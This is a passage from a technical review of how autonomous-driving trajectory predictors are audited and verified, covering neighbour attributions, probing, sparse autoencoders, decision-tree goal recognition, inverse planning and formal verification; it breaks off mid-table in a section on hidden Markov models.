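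*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to apply the method to trajectory predictors, whose designers had credited part of their accuracy to modelling interactions between road users. On nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, Trajectron++, a leading model, had a path error of 0.49 metres whether or not it received data on the target's neighbours. The method attributed almost all of the model's performance to the target's own past movement, and it gave the real neighbours about the same score as a random road user that the team inserted into the scene.

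The same model did use neighbours in professional basketball tracking data, where they mattered more. Removing the other players and the ball raised its error by 36%. Makansi and colleagues point out that a Shapley value near zero can mean either that the neighbours had no influence or that the model failed to learn their influence. In either case, a good score on nuScenes did not show at the time that a model could handle a merge.

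### Neighbours that make forecasts worse

Newer models do use their neighbours, though often badly. In April 2026 Jost and colleagues, at the University of Freiburg and Bosch, published Shapley values for the individual neighbours in five recent predictors. They sorted the neighbours into those that improved a forecast and those that made it worse, then ran each model with all of them, with only the helpful ones and with none. The path errors, in metres, were:

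| Model | Dataset | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, two targets at once | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

The datasets use different scoring rules, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The helpful neighbours lower QEANet's error by 0.155 metres, and adding the remaining neighbours raises it by 0.092 metres, cancelling about 60% of the improvement. The harmful neighbours raise the error much less on the training data, which suggests that QEANet had memorised accidental patterns among them.

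These gaps overstate the problem somewhat, because the team used the real outcome to decide which neighbours were helpful. Even a neighbour whose effect was pure noise would improve the forecast in some scenes by chance, and keeping it only in those scenes would lower the error. No model could match that score on the road, where the outcome isn't known in advance. In MTR and EDA, dropping the harmful neighbours reduces the error by less than a hundredth of a metre. It is fair to say that many neighbours make QEANet's forecasts worse, but the more important result for MTR is that neighbours cut its error by about a fifth.

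The comparison between training runs is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on hindsight in the same way. The team trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They compared which neighbours helped each copy and found agreement close to what chance would produce. For comparison, five coin tosses all come out the same about 6% of the time. Repeated runs of a single copy agreed well, so the disagreement came from training.

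A milder interpretation is that if two cars in a queue carry the same information, one copy may learn to use the first and another copy the second, and both may forecast equally well. But MTR also did poorly against the CausalAgents labels. Relevant road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve its forecasts, and irrelevant ones followed the chance pattern. Removing the irrelevant ones changed MTR's path error by an average of 12.7%, in one direction or the other, and EDA's by 17.0%.

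A buyer may not be able to rely on an audit of this kind after the supplier retrains the model. Even if the training data are identical, the new model may base its predictions on different vehicles.

Jost and colleagues also tried a remedy, called a conditional information bottleneck. It is an extra module that compresses what the model has encoded about the neighbours before combining it with the rest of the scene. Training minimises

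−I(Y; T | X₂) + β I(X₁; T | X₂)

where X₁ is the information about the neighbours, X₂ is the target's own past, T is the compressed version of X₁, Y is the target's future path, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the module for keeping whatever helps to predict the path. The second charges for everything it keeps, at a price of β.

With the module, MTR's error on the full test fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640, but LAformer's rose from 0.948 to 0.985 and BeTop's from 0.988 to 1.018. Removing irrelevant road users changed MTR's error by 11.6% instead of 12.7%, and LAformer's sensitivity to noise in the tracks fell to about a third. The module reduced the influence of neighbours in general but did not fix the choice of neighbours. Separately trained copies of MTR still differed in which neighbours helped, and relevant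 road users were no more likely to help than before. Jost and colleagues say that the module does not solve the core problem.

### Probing for a forecast

An auditor with access to a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, can look for the forecast there. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something of interest from a weighted sum of the activations. The auditor trains the probe while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations hold that information in an easily usable form.

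Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to test whether driving networks predict what other vehicles will do. They mainly studied a small transformer trained to imitate recorded drivers in up to 80,000 Waymo scenes. It outputs only the ego vehicle's next movement, so any forecast of other vehicles has to be implicit. The team divided the area around the ego vehicle into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across, and trained probes to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained the same probes on the raw inputs, because if a probe can get a forecast straight from position and speed, its success doesn't show that the network made one.

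The probes predicted the ego vehicle's future position with a macro F1 above 50%, but scored below 10% for other vehicles. Using the network's internal values instead of the raw inputs raised the scores by about 6 percentage points at one second ahead, and by less than 2 points at four seconds. This is a strict test, because macro F1 gives a square that vehicles rarely enter the same weight as a busy one, and a linear probe misses anything the network stores in a more complicated form. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the network has no forecast, but better evidence that it represents its own plan far more clearly than other drivers' movements.

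The team then examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. Four, three and two seconds beforehand, the probes found only a weak and scattered signal for vehicles near the ego vehicle. The signal became strong in the last second, when the ego vehicle in the slip-road scene would already have to brake hard. A second network, trained by trial and error in simulation, crashed much less often but showed a similar pattern. This result helps to explain the crashes, but it doesn't show how often the network detects danger too late, because a sample of crashes excludes most drives in which it detected the danger in time.

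Jeon and colleagues also removed all other vehicles in simulation. The ego vehicle then left the road more often and made less progress towards its destination, even though driving should be easier without traffic. This repeats the CausalAgents result in a setting where the car acts on its own decisions. More training data reduced the effect.

Finding a forecast inside a network doesn't prove that the planner uses it, and the same doubt applies to the probes that Tesla's engineers use. To test whether the planner used the forecast, the team edited it. A trained probe has a set of weights for each square, and these weights form a direction in the network's internal space that represents "this vehicle will be in this square". The team added that direction to the internal numbers for one neighbouring vehicle and used another probe to read how the ego vehicle's plan changed. In some scenes they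 moved a neighbour's forecast into the ego vehicle's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they corrected a wrong forecast.

The plan changed as intended in a little over 60% of cases for each model: 36 of 59 for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error network and 40 of 64 for SMART, a published trajectory predictor. The imitation network changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where a neighbour's forecast blocked the way, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where the edit should have made that possible. So the internal forecasts do affect the plan, though loosely. The team measured the outcome with a probe and did not count how often random edits produced the same changes, so these figures don't show that the car would have driven more safely.

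### Finding and editing concepts

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. Concept extraction starts from the network's internal activity and asks people to name what turns up. It is difficult because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal numbers x as a combination of learned patterns:

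x ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the patterns, and z records how strongly each one is present. Training forces most entries of z to be zero, in the hope that each remaining pattern will represent one thing.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPAD, which both score a large set of possible paths and choose the best. For GTRS, they used an autoencoder with 256 patterns, up to 64 of which can be active at once. They named patterns by looking at the scenes that activated them most, then measured how much each one affected the model's separate scores for factors such as collisions, traffic lights and progress.

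The audit found two flaws that matter to anyone buying a driving system. Removing the rear camera from iPAD changed nothing inside the model, so it had apparently learned not to use the view behind the car, which a driver would check before changing lane. In GTRS, patterns for "car ahead" affected the traffic-light score. This association is useful on average because cars often stop in front of the ego vehicle at red lights, but a car ahead does not always mean a red light. GTRS scored 99.9% on obeying lights, so the test alone would have given no reason to look for this shortcut. It is unknown whether the shortcut would ever cause a violation.

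The pair then edited the model. They picked three patterns, set them to zero in every scene and tested GTRS again on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other traffic does not react to the car:

| Score (1 is best) | With autoencoder | Three patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
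| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS scored 0.524 overall without the autoencoder. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score slightly, so the gain over the original model is 0.069, not the 0.097 in the table. That is still large for a change that needed no retraining. Some of the gain may come from caution, since a car that travels less far has fewer chances to collide. Removing three random patterns instead, or slowing the original model by the same amount, would be a useful control.

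It is also doubtful that understanding the patterns contributed much to the gain. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the first pattern because it lowered several scores at once, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They did not say what any of the three represents. The edit worked as debugging, but it does not let anyone predict when the missing patterns would have been useful.

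A later study shows why the names given to patterns deserve some suspicion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a single-camera planner. Groups of patterns recovered whether the car was meant to go left, right or straight with 98.3% accuracy, but the intended route was one of the planner's inputs, so the patterns only had to preserve it.

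In a harder test, they used an image editor to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which patterns responded. Then they strengthened those patterns directly, without editing the image, to see whether the planner braked. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance. The correlation between a pattern's response to the image and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so a pattern that becomes active at red lights may have little to do with stopping for them. An auditor who named patterns only from the scenes that activate them would often be wrong about what they do.

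Researchers had been steering motion predictors in similar ways for some time. In *Words in Motion* (2024), Tas and Wagner computed the difference between a network's internal states for two opposite features, then added it back at an adjustable strength. They used sparse autoencoders to make the directions of these differences more distinct. The newest work, *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026), by Tao, Liu and colleagues, covers models that predict how a scene will develop as well as what the car should do. The researchers warn that an autoencoder can accurately reproduce a network's activity even if the patterns it finds have no reliable meaning. Their edits prevented at-fault collisions in simulation, but only in two scenes, which they had selected from the data used to fit the method.

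### Whether a readable model is still needed

These audits strengthen the case for keeping a black-box predictor, because they found problems without needing an interpretable model. They exposed a camera that a model ignored, a traffic-light score that responded to the car ahead, forecasts that changed when irrelevant vehicles were removed, and neighbours whose importance varied between training runs. The most convincing results came from the simplest method, which was to delete part of the input and run the model again. A sceptic could fairly call this ordinary testing with better-chosen tests.

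There is still a case for readable models, though a narrower one. Nobody in these studies planted faults and counted how many the auditors found, so the share of flaws that such audits miss is unknown. An audit can show that a network has a particular flaw, but not that it has no others. Learning even basic facts about a black box also takes an experiment. To find out whether iPAD uses its rear camera, researchers had to remove the camera and measure the effect. With a decision tree, an engineer can read the tests to see whether it uses the gap behind, and can then prove some things about its outputs. Because a black box cannot be read in this way, repairs to it are also uncertain. The bottleneck left the choice of neighbours as erratic as before, and the three deleted patterns remain unidentified.

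Most of this evidence comes from trajectory predictors and whole driving models. Manoeuvre classifiers that use a few dozen measurements are smaller and should be easier to audit by deleting inputs, though the results can be misleading when importance is split among correlated inputs.

How much a buyer can check also depends on access. For deletion tests, the buyer only needs to change the inputs and read the forecasts. Probing and editing require access to the network's internal numbers, and comparing training runs requires the supplier to train several copies. A supplier has little reason to offer this access or the extra copies after the sale, so the buyer should put both in the contract.

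## Decision trees and inverse planning, and what can be proved about them

Brewitt and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and the self-driving company Five AI built GRIT, which predicts which exit a vehicle will take and therefore whether it will turn. Each prediction needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and an engineer can check all of them. The team trained and tested GRIT on three junctions from inD and one roundabout from rounD.

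### From a tracked vehicle to a probability

GRIT makes a prediction in five steps:

1. It lists the goals the vehicle can still reach. These are exits and the ends of visible lanes, which the team marked by hand on a map of each site. A route search drops any goal that the vehicle cannot legally reach from its current position.
2. For each remaining goal it computes nine features: the length of the path to the goal, whether the vehicle is in the correct lane for it, the vehicle's speed, acceleration and angle in its lane, and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front and of any oncoming vehicle.
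3. It passes these features through a decision tree trained for that goal and goal type, such as "straight on" or "turn left". One exit can need several trees, because a car from the west may reach it by driving straight on while a car from the north has to turn across traffic.
4. It starts at 0.5 and multiplies by a weight on each branch the vehicle follows. The product is the goal's likelihood, L.
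5. It combines the likelihoods with prior probabilities, which reflect how often vehicles in the training data had each goal. This is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | features) = L(goal) × prior(goal) / Σ [L(g) × prior(g)]

The sum runs over all the goals the vehicle can reach.

One published tree covers vehicles going straight on at a T-junction called Heckstrasse. One of its leaves applies to a vehicle that is in the correct lane for going straight on but points more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left. The lane has a weight of 1.97 and the angle a weight of 0.30, so the likelihood is 0.5 × 1.97 × 0.30, which comes to 0.291 with the unrounded weights. The leaf means that the vehicle's lane counts strongly in favour of going straight on, but it is pointing left, so it will probably turn.

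The weights come from counts. During training, an algorithm repeatedly picks the test that best separates vehicles that had the goal from vehicles that did not. Each point in the tree then gets the value

L = w₁n₁ / (w₁n₁ + w₀n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of training samples there with and without the goal, and w₁ and w₀ make the two groups count equally overall. Suppose 800 of 1,000 samples had the goal, so that w₁ is 1.25 and w₀ is 5. A leaf with 80 samples that had the goal and 40 that did not gets 100 / (100 + 200) = 0.33, even though two-thirds of its vehicles had the goal. The prior puts the missing information back in step 5. Strictly, L is a probability under equal weighting and not a likelihood. With two goals the difference largely cancels out in Bayes' rule, but with three or more the result is an approximation.

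A branch's weight is the value at its lower end divided by the value at its upper end, so multiplying the weights gives the value at the leaf. This makes the explanation faithful, but each weight depends on the tests before it. The 0.30 is the effect of pointing left among vehicles already in the correct lane, so it isn't a measure of the angle's general importance.

GRIT's decision trees are limited to seven tests in a row, which keeps every explanation short. GRIT was about as accurate as an LSTM at two of the four sites and slightly less accurate at the other two.

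### Inverse planning

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, another readable method, which needs no training on recorded traffic. IGP2 assumes that drivers take sensible routes to their goals, so for each possible goal it checks whether the driver's behaviour so far has been a sensible way to get there.

To do this it compares two plans. One is the best route to the goal from where the vehicle was when the car first saw it. The other consists of what the vehicle has done since then, followed by the best route from its current position. IGP2 gives each plan a reward based on driving time, smoothness, the curvature of the path and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The likelihood of the goal is

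L = exp(β(r_actual − r_best))

where β is a scaling factor that the team set to 1. If the driver has done nothing wasteful for that goal, the two rewards are equal and L is 1.

Suppose a car moves into the right-hand lane shortly before an exit. If the driver wants to exit, the move yields slightly less reward than the best plan, say 0.2 units less, so L = exp(−0.2) = 0.82. If the driver wants to stay on the road, the move puts the car behind slower traffic and yields 2 units less than the best plan, so L = exp(−2) = 0.14. With equal priors, the probability that the car will exit is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.14), or about 86%.

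The explanation is easy to give because it is the computation itself. In one simulated scenario, a car slows down and waits at a junction. Stopping would make no sense if it were going straight on or turning left, so IGP2 infers that it is waiting for an oncoming car to pass before turning right. The ego vehicle uses the wait to enter the road. It completed this scenario in 7.2 seconds on average, while a cautious version that always gave way took 12.9 seconds.

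These simulations favoured IGP2, because the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres as its planner. When Brewitt and colleagues ran IGP2 on the drone recordings of real drivers, it sometimes found no route to the exit the driver took, and so gave the true goal a probability of zero. This happened in about 1% of samples at two of the sites, 7% at another and 10% at the fourth. A zero is worse than a low probability, because a planner that relies on it will not allow for the path the vehicle is about to take.

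Albrecht and colleagues tested a milder form of the same problem by making a simulated car slow down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerate straight on. A version of IGP2 that planned only for the most probable goal had collisions in 2–3% of runs, while the full version, which also planned for less probable goals, had none.

IGP2 is slow because it runs two route searches for every goal and repeats them for every manoeuvre the vehicle might currently be making. It also solves an optimisation problem to smooth the speeds along each route. In the comparison with GRIT, it was the only method too slow to run in real time. The route searches also make formal proofs about IGP2 infeasible.

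### Vehicles the car cannot see

Inverse planning works well even when a vehicle's track has gaps. If the vehicle disappears behind a lorry, IGP2 fills the gap with the best route between the last sighting and the next. Albrecht and colleagues deleted an entire lane change from the track in two scenarios, and the system still identified the vehicle's goal.

A hidden vehicle that affects the target's behaviour is harder to deal with. Suppose the target stops at a junction for no visible reason. Its driver may want to turn across the oncoming lane, part of which is hidden from the ego vehicle by a building. If the ego vehicle assumes that the hidden part is empty, stopping looks irrational for a driver who wants to turn, so the stop counts as evidence against turning even when that is the driver's goal.

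Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended IGP2 to infer the goal and the hidden object together. Their method, GOFI, starts with a 10% chance that a hidden vehicle is present and runs the comparison of plans for every combination. The likelihoods in this example are invented:

| Explanation for the stop | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
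|---|---|---|---|
| Turning, hidden vehicle coming | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 |
| Turning, lane empty | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| Going straight on, hidden vehicle coming | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Going straight on, lane empty | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

The products add up to 0.0925. The two rows with a hidden vehicle make up 51% of that, so the other driver's stop raises the ego vehicle's estimate of the chance of a hidden vehicle from 10% to 51%. Its estimate of the chance of a turn rises from 50% to 73%.

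This takes more computation because GOFI needs two plans for every combination of goal and hidden objects. Each extra hiding place doubles the number of combinations. With three goals and four hiding places, GOFI needs 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 plans for each vehicle observed, although a computer can generate them in parallel.

Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios, each with one hidden object and one visible vehicle. GOFI had fewer collisions than a version that ignored hidden objects. In three scenarios, they also let the ego vehicle see the object once it came into view. GOFI then avoided every collision, while the other version still had some because it reacted too late. The team chose scenarios in which hidden objects mislead goal recognition, so the results do not show how often the method would help in ordinary traffic.

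*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) introduces OGRIT, a successor to GRIT that also uses decision trees. OGRIT first finds the areas the ego vehicle cannot see by drawing lines from the vehicle past the edges of buildings and other traffic. It then adds features that record what is missing, for example that an oncoming vehicle could be hidden. A tree can test an oncoming vehicle's speed only after an earlier test has established that the view is clear, so it never uses an invented value.

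OGRIT also trains one tree for each goal type instead of separate trees for every exit, and uses the same trees at 11 sites from three datasets. A prediction takes 26 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 for GRIT. OGRIT was harder to apply to a roundabout from a dataset it had not trained on. To predict exits there, its developers reduced the model to one feature, the angle between the vehicle and the goal, because that feature transferred well. The other features are just as easy to interpret, but this does not ensure that they are valid at a new site.

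### How a solver checks every case

Reading a single prediction is quick, but reading the whole of GRIT is not. Its four sites need 47 trees, and a tree with seven tests in a row can have up to 128 leaves, which makes as many as 6,016 leaves in total. Brewitt and colleagues therefore used an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that determines whether any set of values can meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The procedure has four steps:

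1. Turn the trees into logic. Every point in a tree gets a variable that is true if the vehicle reaches it. The starting point is always true. A later point is true if the point above it is true and the vehicle's features match the branch between them. Reaching a leaf fixes the likelihood at that leaf's value.
2. Add Bayes' rule as an equation, and require features such as speed to be the same in every goal's tree.
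3. Write down the property to prove, for example that a vehicle in the left-turn lane always has a higher probability of turning left than of going straight on.
4. Add the opposite of that property as a further condition, and have the solver look for feature values that satisfy everything at once.

If it finds none, the property is proved. Any values it does find are a counterexample.

This works because a tree assigns the same likelihood to every vehicle that reaches the same leaf. There are infinitely many possible speeds and angles, but two trees have at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of leaves. The solver only has to determine whether one vehicle could reach both leaves of a pair whose likelihoods break the property. Checking a property took 65.2 milliseconds per tree on average.

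The main results for GRIT and OGRIT were:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| GRIT, Heckstrasse: a vehicle in the left-turn lane will most probably turn left | Proved |
| GRIT, Heckstrasse: a vehicle in the straight-on lane will most probably go straight on | Counterexample |
| GRIT, Heckstrasse: a vehicle in the straight-on lane has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on | Proved |
| GRIT, all sites: being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers its likelihood | Held for 43 of 47 trees |
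| GRIT, all sites: if a vehicle has stopped, oncoming traffic never lowers the likelihood of a goal across that traffic's lane | Held for 44 of 47 trees |
| OGRIT, a junction with two goals: losing sight of the oncoming lane never makes the prediction more certain | Proved |
| OGRIT: a stopped vehicle is more likely to want to turn right if the oncoming lane is hidden than if it is visibly empty | Counterexample |

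Both teams argued that the models behaved sensibly in the counterexamples they examined, and that their own expectations had been too simple. In OGRIT's counterexample, for instance, another vehicle stands 8.5 metres in front of the target, which explains the stop whether or not the oncoming lane is empty. This explanation is convincing, but almost any failure can be explained away afterwards, so a buyer should ask the supplier to state before the check which failures would count as faults.

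### A counterexample worked by hand

The vehicle in GRIT's counterexample is in the straight-on lane at Heckstrasse, 78 metres from its goal. Its speed is zero, its acceleration is −1, and it points 0.03 radians (1.8 degrees) to the left. A stationary vehicle is 33 metres ahead. The trees give a likelihood of 0.04874 for going straight on and 0.9242 for turning left. The final probabilities are 0.2014 and 0.7985, respectively.

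Brewitt and colleagues do not print the priors for this case, but Bayes' rule reveals them. The odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods:

- Final odds of going straight on: 0.2014 / 0.7985 = 0.252
- Ratio of likelihoods: 0.04874 / 0.9242 = 0.0527
- Prior odds: 0.252 / 0.0527 = 4.78

Odds of 4.78 to 1 mean priors of about 0.83 for going straight on and 0.17 for turning left. As a check, 0.04874 × 0.83 = 0.040 and 0.9242 × 0.17 = 0.157, so the first product is about 20% of their sum.

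The proved lower bound of 0.2 therefore depends heavily on the priors. With equal priors, the same vehicle's probability of going straight on would be 0.05. If roadworks sent more drivers left and engineers updated the priors to match, the guarantee would fail without any change to the trees. The value of 0.2014 is also barely above the bound.

The prediction in this case is debatable. Brewitt and colleagues consider it correct because the vehicle is slow, braking and angled to the left. But 1.8 degrees is a slight angle, and the vehicle might be stopping because of the stationary vehicle ahead. Zero speed with negative acceleration is also odd, since it could occur only at the instant a vehicle comes to rest. The solver applies only the physical constraints it is given, so some counterexamples may describe vehicle states that never occur. The recordings could help assess the prediction by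 showing how often drivers in a similar position turned left.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof applies only to the formula given to the solver, which may be narrower than the sentence describing it. GRIT's property about oncoming traffic sounds general, but its formula always places the vehicle in front 100 metres away and compares an oncoming vehicle at 20 metres with one at 100. The proof does not cover an oncoming vehicle at 40 metres.

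Formulas can also contain mistakes. In GRIT's appendix, the formula for the left-turn lane has the two goals swapped, so the printed formula is actually the straight-on property, which failed verification. The printed formula for OGRIT's property about stopped vehicles has its inequality reversed. These errors are probably in the write-up and not in the checks themselves, but a solver would accept either version as valid input, so an auditor should read the formulas as well as their descriptions.

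The proof also doesn't cover perception errors, because it assumes the features are correct. Trees are sensitive to such errors near their thresholds. In the Heckstrasse tree, a vehicle in the correct lane at 0.051 radians to the left gets a likelihood of 0.291. At 0.049 radians it takes the other branch, where the likelihood starts at about 0.99 or higher before any further tests. The two angles differ by about a tenth of a degree, which is probably less than a moving car can measure reliably.

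A further assumption is that every driver is heading for a goal on GRIT's list. GRIT can give probabilities only to those goals, so a driver who pulls over to park will appear to be heading for one of the exits. The published accuracy does not reflect such errors, because the team discarded every vehicle that reached none of the listed goals. OGRIT's developers suggest reporting the goal as "unknown" when every likelihood is low, but leave this to future work.

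GRIT's proofs also apply only to the four sites where it has trees. OGRIT's trees can be used at other sites, and its proofs still hold there, but a proof about how a tree responds to its inputs does not show that drivers at a new junction behave as the tree predicts. Someone also has to think of each property before it can be checked.

Engineers can quickly repeat the proofs after retraining the trees, whereas the audit of a retrained black box may have to start again. Checking one property on all 47 of GRIT's trees would take about three seconds.

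### Proofs about neural networks

Such verification is possible for neural networks, at least small ones. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) verified a neural motion predictor for motorway driving. The predictor took 84 inputs, including the ego vehicle's speed and the positions of its neighbours, and suggested how the ego vehicle should move. The property verified was that it must never suggest a large leftward velocity when another vehicle was on its left. Brewitt and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2021 that such verification was "currently not possible with the deep learning models", and that they knew of no earlier verifiable prediction method for automated vehicles.

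Neural networks are harder to verify than decision trees because they contain many more cases. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each one can double the number of cases. A tree seven tests deep has at most 128 outcomes, whereas a network with 240 ReLUs has up to 2²⁴⁰ combinations of zero and positive outputs. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the work still grows quickly as networks get larger.

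Cheng and colleagues' solver took 5.4 seconds to find the maximum sideways velocity for their smallest network, with 4 × 10 neurons, and 3.7 hours for one with 4 × 50. It ran out of time on the largest, with 4 × 60, but in about three hours it proved that the velocity could never exceed 3 metres per second. Although the networks were all trained on the same data, their maximum velocities ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all of them met the safety requirement.

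Newer tools handle much larger networks by calculating bounds instead of exact answers. They start with a range for each input and work out, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. This range can be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −1 to 1. Analysing each half of the input range separately narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5, and further splits narrow it again. Better methods also track how the neurons depend on the input, so their ranges are tighter.

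In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied this approach to four networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The largest had 101,888 neurons, and each check took a few minutes on one graphics processor. For each point on the road, they took one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and calculated how far the steering could drift for any blend of the two. On the simulated highway, every result agreed with what happened when the car drove the route.

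The results on a second road were less clear. A network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in full fog, although its calculated steering drift there was 69% of the permitted amount. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to a blend of 41% fog, where the drift just exceeds the limit. But the car was driving in full fog, so this does not explain those laps. They suggest instead that the safety limit leaves out some cause of failure. Ghalan and colleagues argue more convincingly that the main difficulty is now describing the conditions to check, rather than the solver. They had to leave out rain, for example, because the simulator draws it differently each time.

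Researchers have also checked neural networks that control a car's motion on a straight motorway. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a complete account of two such networks' unsafe behaviours, relative to a driving model whose developers had proved it safe.

For trajectory predictors, most recent work proves a different kind of property, namely that small errors in the input cannot change the forecast much. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, did this for pedestrians with a technique called randomised smoothing. They add random noise to a pedestrian's recorded track 100 times, run the predictor on each copy and take the median forecast. If the total error in the track is at most R, the median must stay between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts:

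Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

Here σ is the size of the added noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R at 0.1 metres and σ at 0.2, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles. The method doesn't use the network's internals, so it works for a model of any size. A prediction takes less than a tenth of a second. With only 100 copies, however, the percentiles are estimates.

Smoothing hardly affected accuracy. The final position error of one predictor, EqMotion, rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, but the guaranteed worst case was 2.07 metres. The guarantee also covers only very small errors in past positions. The 0.1-metre limit applies to nine positions combined, or about 3 centimetres each if the error is evenly spread. That is roughly the accuracy of highD's drone recordings, and a moving car's sensors will often be less accurate.

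Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, went further by covering nearly all of a predictor's possible forecasts instead of only the best one. The guaranteed radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a cautious estimate of how often the forecasts remain acceptable when the track contains noise. If all 1,000 noisy copies pass, p is about 0.992. With σ at 0.3 metres this gives 0.3 × 2.43 = 0.73 metres, the largest radius that the team could obtain in that test. An earlier method, *TrajPAC* (2023), left the predictor unchanged and checked a simple approximation of it, which gives a weaker guarantee.

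But this test allowed forecasts an average error of up to 2 metres, enough to confuse the pavement with the road. At that threshold, two of the four predictors got no guarantee. The check also requires the pedestrian's actual future path, so engineers can run it on recordings but not in a moving car.

These guarantees are not direct substitutes for GRIT's:

| Study | Model | What the guarantee covers | Time |
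|---|---|---|---|
| Brewitt and colleagues | Trees with up to 7 tests in a row | Relations between named features and goals, for all feature values | 65 ms per tree |
| Cheng and colleagues | 4 × 10 to 4 × 60 neurons | Sideways velocity when a vehicle is on the left | 5 seconds to 3.7 hours |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 5,152 to 101,888 neurons | Steering drift for blends of recorded images | Minutes |
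| Bahari and colleagues | Predictors of any size | Change in one forecast after a small error in the track | Under 0.1 seconds |

A smoothed predictor can be stable and still wrong, because its guarantee does not cover lanes, exits or right of way. GRIT's trees respond sensibly to the correct lane in nearly every case, but near many of their thresholds they would fail a test of stability under small changes in input.

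Current methods cannot yet prove properties like GRIT's for a large predictor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes neural network verification as an open problem, as does *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) for networks that drive. Several of the competition's tools accept recurrent networks and transformers, but its test for image transformers used models with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which the test's designers had shrunk to make verification feasible. The trajectory predictor MultiPath++ has more than 1,600 times that many parameters.

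The difficulty of proving properties of a network depends on its inputs as well as its size. Another of the competition's tests includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. GRIT has just nine input features, and properties are easy to write in terms of them because they include concepts such as "in the correct lane". A small neural network with the same nine inputs might well allow similar proofs. No published work appears to have compared the two, so it is unclear how much of GRIT's advantage comes from the trees and how much from its short list of named inputs.

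## Models built from named driving variables

Like GRIT, several other kinds of predictor start from quantities that engineers already use, such as the gap to the car ahead, its relative speed, or the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). Some also name the links between these variables. How explainable these models are depends on the computation that turns the named variables into a named manoeuvre. Their developers usually call them explainable, but in some of them this computation is about as hard to follow as an LSTM's.

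### Hidden Markov models

Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering approach*, built a hidden Markov model for highD. Its three hidden states are the driver's possible intentions: to keep lane, change left or change right within a set time, usually four seconds. The model needs three sets of numbers:

- Transition probabilities give the chance that the intention changes from one video frame to the next. Three states need nine of them, which the team estimated from the recordings.
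- Observation probabilities give the likelihood of the current measurements under each intention.
- The starting belief is one third for each intention.

At every frame, the model updates its belief in each intention s:

new belief(s) ∝ likelihood(s) × Σ [old belief(r) × transition(r → s)]

The sum runs over the three possible previous intentions r, and a final scaling makes the new beliefs add up to one.

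Take some invented numbers. A driver who is keeping lane has a 98% chance of still doing so at the next frame and a 1% chance of switching to each side. A driver who intends to change lane has a 2% chance of giving up. The new measurements show the target drifting slightly left towards a free lane, which is four times as likely if the driver is changing left as if the driver is keeping lane:

| Intention | Old belief | After transitions | Likelihood | Product | New belief |
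|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.80 | 0.788 | 0.2 | 0.158 | 55% |
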